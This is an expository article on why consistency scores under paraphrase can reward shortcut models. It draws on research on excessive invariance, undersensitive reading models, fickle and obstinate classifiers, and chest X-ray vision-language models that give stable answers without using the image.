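# Consistency scores, shortcuts and what a valid robustness score must check

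## What a consistency score measures and what it leaves out

A machine-learning model is robust when it keeps giving right answers after its input changes in ways that do not matter to the task. To measure this, researchers often alter each item in a test set without changing its right answer, for example by rewording it, and count how often the model's answer stays the same. This consistency score needs no new labels and works for text, images and questions about images. However, a model that ignores the relevant evidence can score 100% and can rank above a model that uses it.

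### One question in three wordings

Suppose a program receives a chest X-ray and the question "Is there a pleural effusion?" (a build-up of fluid around the lungs). Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, pair that question with the paraphrase "Can pleural effusion be identified?" The paraphrase is a meaning-preserving perturbation, a change to the input that leaves the right answer unchanged. A meaning-changing edit is a small change that alters the right answer, such as asking "Is the chest free of pleural effusion?" instead. The consistency score is the share of cases in which the program's answer stays the same under perturbations meant to preserve meaning, and the flip rate is the share in which it changes.

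Studies differ in what they count as a case. Suppose the program answers yes to the original question, yes to the first paraphrase and no to the second. The flip rate is one in two if each paraphrase counts separately. Sadanandan and Behzadan count a question as flipped if any paraphrase disagrees with the original, so their flip rate would be 100%. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) compares every pair of wordings, and here one of the three pairs agrees. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports, among other figures, a mismatch rate, which compares the original answer with the majority answer over all wordings. Both are yes in this example, so there is no mismatch.

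The any-paraphrase rule also becomes stricter as the number of paraphrases grows. If each one flips the answer 5% of the time, independently of the others, five paraphrases will produce at least one flip on about 23% of questions. For this reason, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade a robot's progress towards a goal, reports both whether a contradiction occurs anywhere in a set of paraphrases and how often the answer to a single paraphrase differs from the answer to the reference wording.

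"Consistency" also has a second, easily confused meaning. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) uses it for the share of question bundles in which a model gets every question right. The questions in a bundle differ minimally and may have different answers. For example, one bundle asks which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and then which has fewer. This measure tests correctness and is much stricter than agreement between paraphrases.

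### The formula, and what a flip proves

Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, and $T$ for a meaning-preserving change. The consistency score is

$$C = P[\,f(x) = f(T(x))\,]$$

and, with one altered version per item, the flip rate is $1 - C$. On a test set of $N$ items the estimate of $C$ is simply the number of unchanged answers divided by $N$. Accuracy, by comparison, is $P[f(x) = y]$, where $y$ is the right answer. There is no $y$ in the formula for $C$. Elazar and colleagues intended this: they state that consistency does not require factually correct answers, and they measure correctness separately. *UniArk* (2024), a study of how to extract facts from language models, notes the same limit in earlier consistency measures and adds a version restricted to correct predictions.

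A consistency score can reveal errors without an answer key. If a question has only one right answer and a model gives two that contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Some questions have several right answers. Asked which country borders Greece, a model could correctly say Albania once and Bulgaria the next time, so Elazar and colleagues leave such relations out of their consistency measure. Inferring an error from a contradiction also depends on $T$ preserving the meaning, which requires a separate semantic-preservation check.

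Accuracy alone can miss these contradictions. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, a benchmark of several kinds of consistency, give a worked example in which a model gets eight of ten original items right and eight of the ten altered ones, but its errors fall on different items. Four of the ten answers have changed, while accuracy has stayed the same. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put paraphrased factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, ranging from a small Qwen 3 to GPT-4.1, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy mostly shifted by 5 points or less, yet in the worst cases 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse, and 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, 15% to 30% of questions received two or more different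 answers across paraphrases.

A low consistency score is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with a model, but it is a mistake to read a high score as evidence that the model has no problems.

### How a shortcut wins

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but isn't the evidence the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, which was the relevant evidence. It did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the positions no longer matched. A grounded answer depends on the relevant evidence in the right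 way, so it changes correctly when that evidence changes.

With these terms the argument against ranking models by consistency takes four steps.

1. Let $s(x)$ be a shortcut feature, and suppose the perturbation does not touch it, so that $s(T(x)) = s(x)$.
2. A model that uses only this feature computes $f(x) = g(s(x))$ for some rule $g$. Then $f(T(x)) = g(s(T(x))) = g(s(x)) = f(x)$ on every item. Its consistency is 100%, however often $g$ gives the wrong answer.
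3. A second model forms an estimate of the evidence and answers yes when the estimate passes a threshold. It does this imperfectly, and a new wording nudges the estimate a little. For items close to the threshold (the decision boundary) the nudge is enough to carry the estimate across, and the answer flips. Its consistency is below 100%.
4. Whoever picks the model with the higher score picks the shortcut.

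A consistency score can catch a shortcut only if the perturbation disturbs it. Moving the star to another corner breaks the location rule and lowers the score, but changing the star's size leaves the rule intact. Rewording a question about an X-ray leaves most candidate shortcuts intact too, because the paraphrase usually keeps the name of the disease.

The third step applies only to models that sometimes misread the evidence. A model that always read it correctly would also score 100% and tie with the shortcut. The argument also doesn't establish how common the problem is among real models, though Sadanandan and Behzadan found that chest X-ray models with lower flip rates tended to have more answers that were both stable and unchanged without the image.

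### A hundred questions

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, each with one paraphrase, and the right answer is yes for 80 of them. A model that always answers yes is 80% accurate and 100% consistent. A model that reads the evidence is 85% accurate but changes its answer on 12 of the paraphrases, so it is 88% consistent. If six of those changes are from right to wrong and six are from wrong to right, its accuracy on the paraphrases is also 85%.

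| Right answers | Model | Right on the original | Same answer on the paraphrase | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 yes, 20 no | Constant yes | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 80 yes, 20 no | Reader of the evidence | 85 | 88 | 79 |
| 50 yes, 50 no | Constant yes | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 yes, 50 no | Reader of the evidence | 85 | 88 | 79 |
| 50 yes, 50 no | Guesser from wording | 80 | 100 | 80 |

The constant answer ranks first on consistency by 12 points. More surprisingly, the last column shows that it still leads by one question on the unbalanced set when the score requires right answers on both wordings.

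Elazar and colleagues compared language models with a baseline that always predicts the most common answer for each type of fact. The baseline was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, while RoBERTa-large, one of the models, was 56.3% consistent and 43.2% accurate. On their strict measure, which gives credit only if every wording yields the right answer, the baseline scored 23.1%, slightly above RoBERTa-large's 22.5% but below BERT-large's 29.5%.

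Balancing the labels deals with the constant answer. With 50 yes and 50 no its accuracy falls to 50%, which is what a coin would get, while the reader stays at 85% if it is about equally good on both kinds of question. (The constant answer's consistency is still 100%. Accuracy is what gives it away.)

The guesser in the last row can still score well after the answers are balanced. Suppose 50 of 100 questions name a common finding and 50 name a rare one, and the right answer is yes for 40 of the common findings and 10 of the rare ones, so that yes and no are each right 50 times. A model that ignores the image and answers yes to every common finding and no to every rare one is right 80 times. Its answers never change between paraphrases, because the paraphrases keep the name of the finding. If the correlation were slightly stronger, with yes correct for 45 of the common findings and 5 of the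 rare ones, the model would be right 90 times and beat the reader in every column.

Correlations this strong occur in established test sets. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and must decide whether the first, called the premise, implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022) reports 89.20% accuracy for a model that received both sentences and 69.76% for one that received only the second. The correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, and random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so the second model's accuracy above that level comes from the wording of the second sentence.

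### Reliability and validity

The social sciences have long had terms for this problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to computing, using a person's height as an example. Each reading with a ruler equals the true height plus an error, $\hat h_n = h + \epsilon_n$. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, men and women both overstate their heights, men by more, and averaging many reports does not remove the excess.

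Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, so it depends on random scatter. Validity is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, and systematic error can reduce it. A ruler with its first two centimetres sawn off is as reliable as an intact one, but measuring from the cut end always gives a reading two centimetres too high.

A consistency score measures reliability, because asking a model the same question in new words is like taking a second reading with the same ruler. Whether the answer depends on the fluid in the patient's chest is a question of validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, treats validity and consistent scoring as separate conditions, both necessary. Much published work checks only consistency. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper on language models that grade other models' output, Chehbouni,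 Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers have mostly examined whether such judges are consistent over repeated runs and small changes of style, and have done much less on whether the grades are valid.

Better statistics for reliability help only part of the way. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, compare a model's predictions across 96 ways of setting up the same prompt, and use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

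$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of yes and no. For the constant answer both are 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which at least shows that something is wrong. For the reader on the unbalanced set, kappa is about 0.71 if the reader is equally accurate on both kinds of question. The guesser that relies on wording gets a perfect 1. Like balancing the labels, correcting for chance exposes the constant answer but not the guesser.

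### Tests that expect the answer to change

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave language researchers a broader set of tests with CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing and treats the model as a black box. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs labelled data. A third type, the minimum functionality test, uses simple labelled examples to check one ability, and Ribeiro and colleagues recommend it particularly for catching shortcuts. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests with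 an added negative phrase.

A consistency score is an invariance test used alone. Adding a directional test helps, but it matters what that test requires. The airline example requires only that the prediction not become more positive, so a model that always gives the same answer passes. That model fails only when the test requires the answer to change.

Jang and colleagues impose that stronger requirement. Their negational measure reverses the meaning of a sentence, by inserting "not" or substituting an antonym, in items where the reversal changes the right answer. It counts every unchanged prediction as a fault, so a model that always gives the same answer fails on every item. When deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the large version of the language model Electra changed its answer on only 5.5% of paraphrased items, but wrongly kept its answer on 77.0% of items with a reversed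 meaning. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same model changed 8.9% of its answers under paraphrase and wrongly kept just 17.3% under reversal. The paraphrase figures for the two tasks are close together, so they gave no reason to expect the large gap between the reversal figures.

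## Classifiers that ignore changes they should notice

The gap Jang and colleagues found between paraphrase and reversal has an older counterpart in image classification. Robustness research there focused on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see the same thing but a classifier's answer changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite fault, in which the image changes in a way that is obvious to people but the classifier's answer stays the same. They named this fault excessive invariance. An image that exposes it is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

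### Different pictures with identical scores

To find such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, so it can also turn a complete list back into an image. Only a few of the numbers, the class scores, affect the network's decision. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. This network was about as accurate as common ones of the time. An approximate version of the method also worked on ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards.

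The researchers traced the fault to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels but does not push a network to use more evidence once a few features are enough. They tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, by adding a shortcut to the training images in the form of a pixel whose position indicated the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but mislabeled 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel. When the researchers instead matched each digit to a type of background texture in training and paired textures and digits at random in the test, the error was 87.8%.

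They added a training term that uses a second classifier. This classifier learns to predict the digit from the unused numbers, while the main network learns to leave no information about the digit in them. In the reversible network, this cut the error from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures, where the network still misread most of the digits.

### How a 3 becomes a 5 within the permitted distance

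Those altered images could differ from the originals by any amount. Research on defences usually limits the size of the change, assuming that a small enough change preserves meaning. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to be robust within such a limit were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers were. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then explained why and used human raters to check the altered images.

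The limit can take several forms. In MNIST each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, while an $\ell_0$ limit caps the number of pixels that change. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging alteration $\Delta$ within the limit and trains the model to give the original label $y$ anyway. The quantity it tries to minimise is the robust error,

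$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta) \ne y\}\Big]$$

This is stricter than a consistency score because the original answer must be right and a single alteration that changes it counts as a failure. But the formula keeps the same $y$ for every altered image, which is correct only if no alteration within the limit changes the digit.

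Tramèr and colleagues looked for alterations that change which digit an image shows. For a given test image, they searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. Under the $\ell_0$ limit, they copied only the clusters of pixels that mattered from the match into the test image. In one case, changing 20 of the image's 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, they blended the test image towards its match as far as $\varepsilon$ allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

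Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a digit other than the original, so success did not depend on any model. The raters were reliable, as all of them gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified images. The automated method succeeded in 55% of cases under the $\ell_0$ limit, 21% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 37% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Alterations made by hand succeeded in 26% of cases at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 88% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

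These images undermined a defence that came with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test images, the proof showed that no alteration up to $\varepsilon = 0.4$ could change the model's answer from the original label. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, the model's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the raters' label only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, it matched the raters' label 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the model's answer won't change, and for most of the hand-altered images that answer is wrong.

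Other defences showed the same pattern. The table compares four models at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. ABS and Binary-ABS are two defences from earlier work.

| Model | Gives the original label under ordinary attack | Gives the raters' label when the digit has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

Anyone choosing by the middle column would pick the model in the bottom row, which got every changed digit wrong. The right-hand column is based on only about 21 images, so 33% is seven images. On the larger set at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the undefended model matched the raters on 51% of images, and Binary-ABS matched them on 8%.

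### Why a mismatched distance forces a choice

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with meaning if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel distances do not meet this condition. By one common measure, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image exactly as much as adding noise too faint to see.

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest alteration that turns image $x$ into another class. The argument then runs as follows.

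1. Because the distance is misaligned, for some $x$ there is an image $x_1$ of the same class that lies farther away than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. There is also an image $x_2$ of a different class at exactly $\varepsilon^*(x)$.
2. Suppose the training limit is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$. Nothing in the robustness target covers $x_1$, so the model may change its answer there even though the class is the same.
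3. Suppose the limit is large enough to cover $x_1$. It then covers $x_2$ as well, and a model that meets the target must give $x_2$ the label of $x$, which is wrong.
4. No choice of limit rules out both errors.

An aligned distance would solve the problem, but finding one is no easier than finding a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could store a single labelled example of each digit and always classify new images correctly by giving each the label of its nearest example.

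A model can be wrong in this way and still do well on the ordinary test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a small artificial task. The true class is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. A second feature, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$. It has almost no connection with the class in general, but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up data that researchers train and test on. A change slightly larger than ½ reverses $x_1$, and the true class with it, but no change smaller than 1 can reverse $x_2$. A model trained to withstand changes of 0.99 therefore does best by relying on $x_2$. Training for stability favors this shortcut because it is harder to disturb than the evidence. MNIST has similar features. The number of bright pixels in an image is fairly predictive of an 8 there and survives alterations of 0.4, though it is presumably a poor guide to 8s in general.

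### Questions with the wrong name in them

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) observed that their attacks succeeded because reading models overlook small changes that completely alter a sentence's meaning. They contrasted this with attacks on image models, which exploit too much sensitivity to small changes.

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, measured how often this happens. They used SQuAD2.0, in which a model either answers a question from a passage or reports that the passage contains no answer. One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, the language model BERT answered San Mateo with 98% probability. It gave the same answer with 99% probability when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was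 renamed after the attack.

The attack by Welbl and colleagues replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, up to six times in succession. It counts as a success only if the model gives its original answer with higher probability than before. In their largest search, it succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa, a later model. Replacing ordinary words with others of the same part of speech worked on up to 95% of questions for BERT. However, a replacement does not always change the right answer, so they inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind. They judged 84% of the name replacements valid, but only 51% of the word replacements. Applying the 84% rate to BERT's 54.7% still leaves about 46% of questions.

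The researchers reduced BERT's error rate on name replacements from 54.7% to 18.9% by adding randomly altered questions, labelled as unanswerable, to its training data. Its overall F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) stayed at 76.5%, but its score on answerable questions fell from 77.1% to 72.2% while its score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. Some of the gain therefore came from BERT reporting more often that there was no answer.

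A further experiment gives better evidence that the model had learned to use more of the question. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages that each contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model can solve these by picking out the number and ignoring everything else. They then tested it on passages with several candidates. Training with the altered questions raised its F1 score from 48.0% to 58.9% for numbers and from 58.2% to 65.6% for dates. A control model trained without the shortcut reached about 80% on both, so this had removed only part of the problem.

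### Fickle and obstinate models

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether fixing one of two faults in a language model worsens the other. They call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning of the input stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. They tested for fickleness by replacing words with synonyms, and for obstinacy by replacing one word with its antonym. For example, BERT correctly judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, BERT still judged them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

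They compared several training methods, including SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms throughout training, and A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Lower figures are better.

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
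|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much less fickle but increased their obstinacy, by about 6 percentage points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions from Quora, obstinacy rose by between 5 and 6 points for both models. A2T's antonym figures on MNLI are within about a point of normal training, although Chen and colleagues describe it, too, as leaving models more exposed to antonyms. On the Quora task, A2T reduced BERT's fickleness on synonyms from 21.2% to 14.7% and its obstinacy on antonyms from 44.9% to 36.3%.

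The last row of the table is their own method, which trains on both kinds of replacement. For an input $x$ with a synonym version $\tilde x_f$ and an antonym version $\tilde x_o$, it adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,\tilde x_f) + m - d(x,\tilde x_o)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs. The penalty disappears once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin $m$. Compared with normal training, the method reduced both faults and changed accuracy by less than one point. It did not match SAFER on synonyms.

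Replacing a word with its antonym sometimes doesn't change the right answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of changing "great" to "bad" in a remark about the weather that goes on to suggest going out anyway. Some answers counted as obstinate were therefore correct, so the antonym figures are probably too high for every method.

### Scoring both faults in image-text models

Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measures both faults in models that score how well a caption fits an image. The benchmark, published in November 2025, starts from 40,000 photographs with five human captions each. Simple rules generate paraphrases, mostly by adding a phrase such as "a photo of", and false captions that change one object, colour or number. Write $s(I,c)$ for the score of image $I$ with caption $c$, $c'$ for a paraphrase and $c^\dagger$ for a false caption.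 The metrics are

$$E_{inv} = \mathbb{E}\,|s(I,c) - s(I,c')|, \qquad E_{sens} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(I,c) - s(I,c^\dagger)\,]$$

together with the positive rate, the share of comparisons in which the true caption scores higher than the false one. A good model has a low invariance error $E_{inv}$, a high sensitivity $E_{sens}$ and a positive rate near 1. A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of 0, but its sensitivity and positive rate would be 0 too.

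Lee tested nine models, and several change places depending on the metric.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |

EVA02-CLIP ranks first of the nine on invariance and third on sensitivity, while OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 ranks fifth on invariance and first on sensitivity. However, the gap between their positive rates is small, and the other two metrics depend on how spread out a model's scores are. SigLIP large shows more clearly that a model can have low invariance error and still miss changes that matter. Its invariance error is close to OpenCLIP's and a third of SigLIP2's, yet it scores the true caption higher only 54% of the time, barely above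 the 50% expected by chance.

The ranking also depends on the paraphrases. When Lee used rewordings that changed the grammar or vocabulary, EVA02-CLIP's error rose from 0.004 to 0.009, level with the two CLIP models, so its first place depended a good deal on the simple templates. Lee left human checking of the generated captions to future work.

### Whether the trade-off is necessary

The two goals are compatible, because a classifier that always gave the label people give would ignore every harmless change and respond to every meaningful one. Tramèr and colleagues derived a conflict between correct labels and a target that requires one label for everything within a fixed distance of an input. If every perturbation in the training set preserved meaning, the conflict would disappear. To that extent the trade-off comes from a badly chosen set of perturbations, which is why semantic-preservation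 checks matter.

Models trained on a safer set of changes can still ignore changes they should notice, because they extend what they learn beyond that set. Tramèr and colleagues found that even training with limits below 0.1 left models more vulnerable to digit-changing alterations than an undefended model. Models trained with a limit of 0.2 were also worse than undefended ones on alterations of 0.3 or more. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but models trained against large alterations still did worse than the undefended one. This evidence all comes from MNIST, which they chose because no other vision task then had models with strong robustness of this kind.

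The language results are less uniform. Besides the A2T figures, Chen and colleagues found no significant trade-off on MNLI when they added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym. In Lee's comparison, the CLIP-type models beat the SigLIP models on both invariance and sensitivity, so better invariance can accompany better sensitivity. But these models differ in many respects, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of training one of them harder on paraphrases alone.

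Training on both kinds of example looks like the most promising solution, provided the labels are correct. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) followed up the MNIST work in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. After normal training, their network classified none of the ordinary adversarial examples correctly and 80.0% of the digit-changing ones. Conventional adversarial training changed these figures to 88.9% and 57.9%. Training on both kinds together gave 79.0% and 71.0%, a much better balance, though each figure was below the best achieved for that kind of example.

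For that run, ten people had relabelled 500 digit-changing images, because Rauter and colleagues found that the generating algorithm's labels were often wrong. The choice of labels made a large difference when they trained the adversarially trained network on these images in a separate, later stage. With the human labels, it scored 52.1% on ordinary adversarial examples and 67.0% on digit-changing ones. With the algorithm's labels, it scored 17.4% and 28.0%, both lower than before this stage.

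## Chest X-ray models that answer consistently without the image

Unlike the image classifiers described so far, which take only an image, a vision-language model takes an image and a question, so it can answer from the question's wording without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model adapted to medicine, answered 2,513 of the paper's yes/no questions about chest X-rays, and every answer was yes.

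Rewording the question cannot expose a model that answers consistently without the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan add a text-only baseline in two papers, asking the same model the same question with the X-ray removed. They found that many stable answers stay the same. It is harder to tell what this proves about a model, because the result also depends on the mix of correct answers in the test set and on how the model behaves without an image.

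### A blank image in place of the X-ray

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) assembled 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 paraphrases that a language model had screened for changes of meaning. They ran two further tests on three models, using 2,499 questions from the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, about whether a finding is present. In the first test, they replaced the X-ray with a blank image and counted how often the answer stayed the same, which they call text-only agreement, although the model still receives the blank image. In the second, they substituted a different patient's X-ray and counted how often the answer changed, which they call swap sensitivity. The flip rate follows the any-paraphrase rule.

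| Model | Flip rate | Text-only agreement | Swap sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B flips its answers about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B, but its answers are more likely to stay the same when the X-ray is replaced with a blank image or another patient's X-ray. It is the most accurate of the three models on questions with verified labels, at 74.8%, compared with 71.2% for MedGemma-4B and 68.4% for CheXagent. A hospital that chose by accuracy and flip rate would therefore pick the model whose answers depend least on the image.

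Sadanandan and Behzadan describe this as a trade-off between robustness and grounding, but CheXagent does not fit that pattern. It has the highest flip rate, so under a simple trade-off, it should also have the lowest text-only agreement and the highest swap sensitivity. But MedGemma-4B does better on all three measures.

The flip rates on blank images help explain why. On questions about the presence of a finding, MedGemma-4B flips on 44.3% with a blank image and 18.2% with a real X-ray, so the X-ray seems to make its answers more consistent. CheXagent flips on 29.3% with a blank image and 28.1% with a real one. Its instability apparently comes from the wording and has little to do with what the X-ray shows, so a high flip rate is not evidence that a model uses the image.

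Even the ranking of the two MedGemma models by consistency depends on how flips are counted. When Sadanandan and Behzadan counted each paraphrase separately and kept only those that passed the screening, MedGemma-4B flipped on 6.7% of MIMIC paraphrases and MedGemma-27B on 10.6%. By this count, the larger model is less consistent, and the trade-off between the two disappears.

They also reduced flips without making MedGemma-4B rely more on the question. They found a feature inside the model that responds to how formally a question is phrased, and set it to zero. On 4,407 MIMIC questions, the flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while text-only agreement fell from 66.4% to 63.1% and swap sensitivity rose from 30.8% to 32.4%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 percentage points. The gains in image use are small, but they would not occur if reducing flips necessarily made the model use the image less.

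Two unrelated series of answers, each half yes and half no, would agree 50% of the time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, ran seven models on three sets of medical yes/no questions and found that answers without the image matched answers with it 60.4% of the time on average. Compared with that average, MedGemma-4B's 66% agreement looks ordinary and MedGemma-27B's 85% looks high. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and a set with mostly yes or mostly no answers raises agreement for every model. Swap sensitivity also has to be compared with a baseline. If one patient in ten has a finding, two patients picked at random differ on it only 18% of the time, so even a perfect reader would usually give the same answer after a swap.

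### Two tests for each case

Averages like these do not tell us whether the stable answers are the same ones that survive without the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, published in March 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan apply both tests to every case. Write $f(x,q)$ for the answer to question $q$ about X-ray $x$, and $f(\varnothing,q)$ for the answer with no image at all. A case is consistent if

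$$f(x,q) = f(x,q_k) \quad \text{for every paraphrase } q_k$$

and image-reliant if

$$f(x,q) \neq f(\varnothing,q)$$

The two tests together sort the cases into four quadrants.

| | Answer changes without the X-ray | Answer stays the same without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every paraphrase | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answer to at least one | Fragile | Worst |

The study tests five configurations of two medical models. Three are MedGemma-4B as released and two fine-tuned versions of it, one with changes to five of its 34 layers ("targeted") and one with changes to all of them ("full"). The other two are LLaVA-Rad, a model specialised in radiology, as released and in one fine-tuned version. All the fine-tuning rewarded matching answers to paraphrases of the same question.

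One dataset has 98 MIMIC questions, each with five paraphrases, and about equal numbers of yes and no answers. The other has 861 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 81% of the correct answers are yes. LLaVA-Rad gave usable answers to only 78 of the MIMIC questions and 732 of the PadChest questions. The last column of the table below shows the share of all answers, stable or not, that stay the same without the X-ray. It is the sum of the Dangerous and Worst cases, recomputed from the published counts.

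| Model | Dataset | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst | Unchanged without X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, released | MIMIC | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma, targeted | MIMIC | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% | 65.3% |
| MedGemma, full | MIMIC | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad, released | MIMIC | 30.8% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
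| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | MIMIC | 21.8% | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% | 67.9% |
| MedGemma, released | PadChest | 81.7% | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma, targeted | PadChest | 43.6% | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma, full | PadChest | 23.8% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, released | PadChest | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | PadChest | 25.4% | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% | 64.9% |

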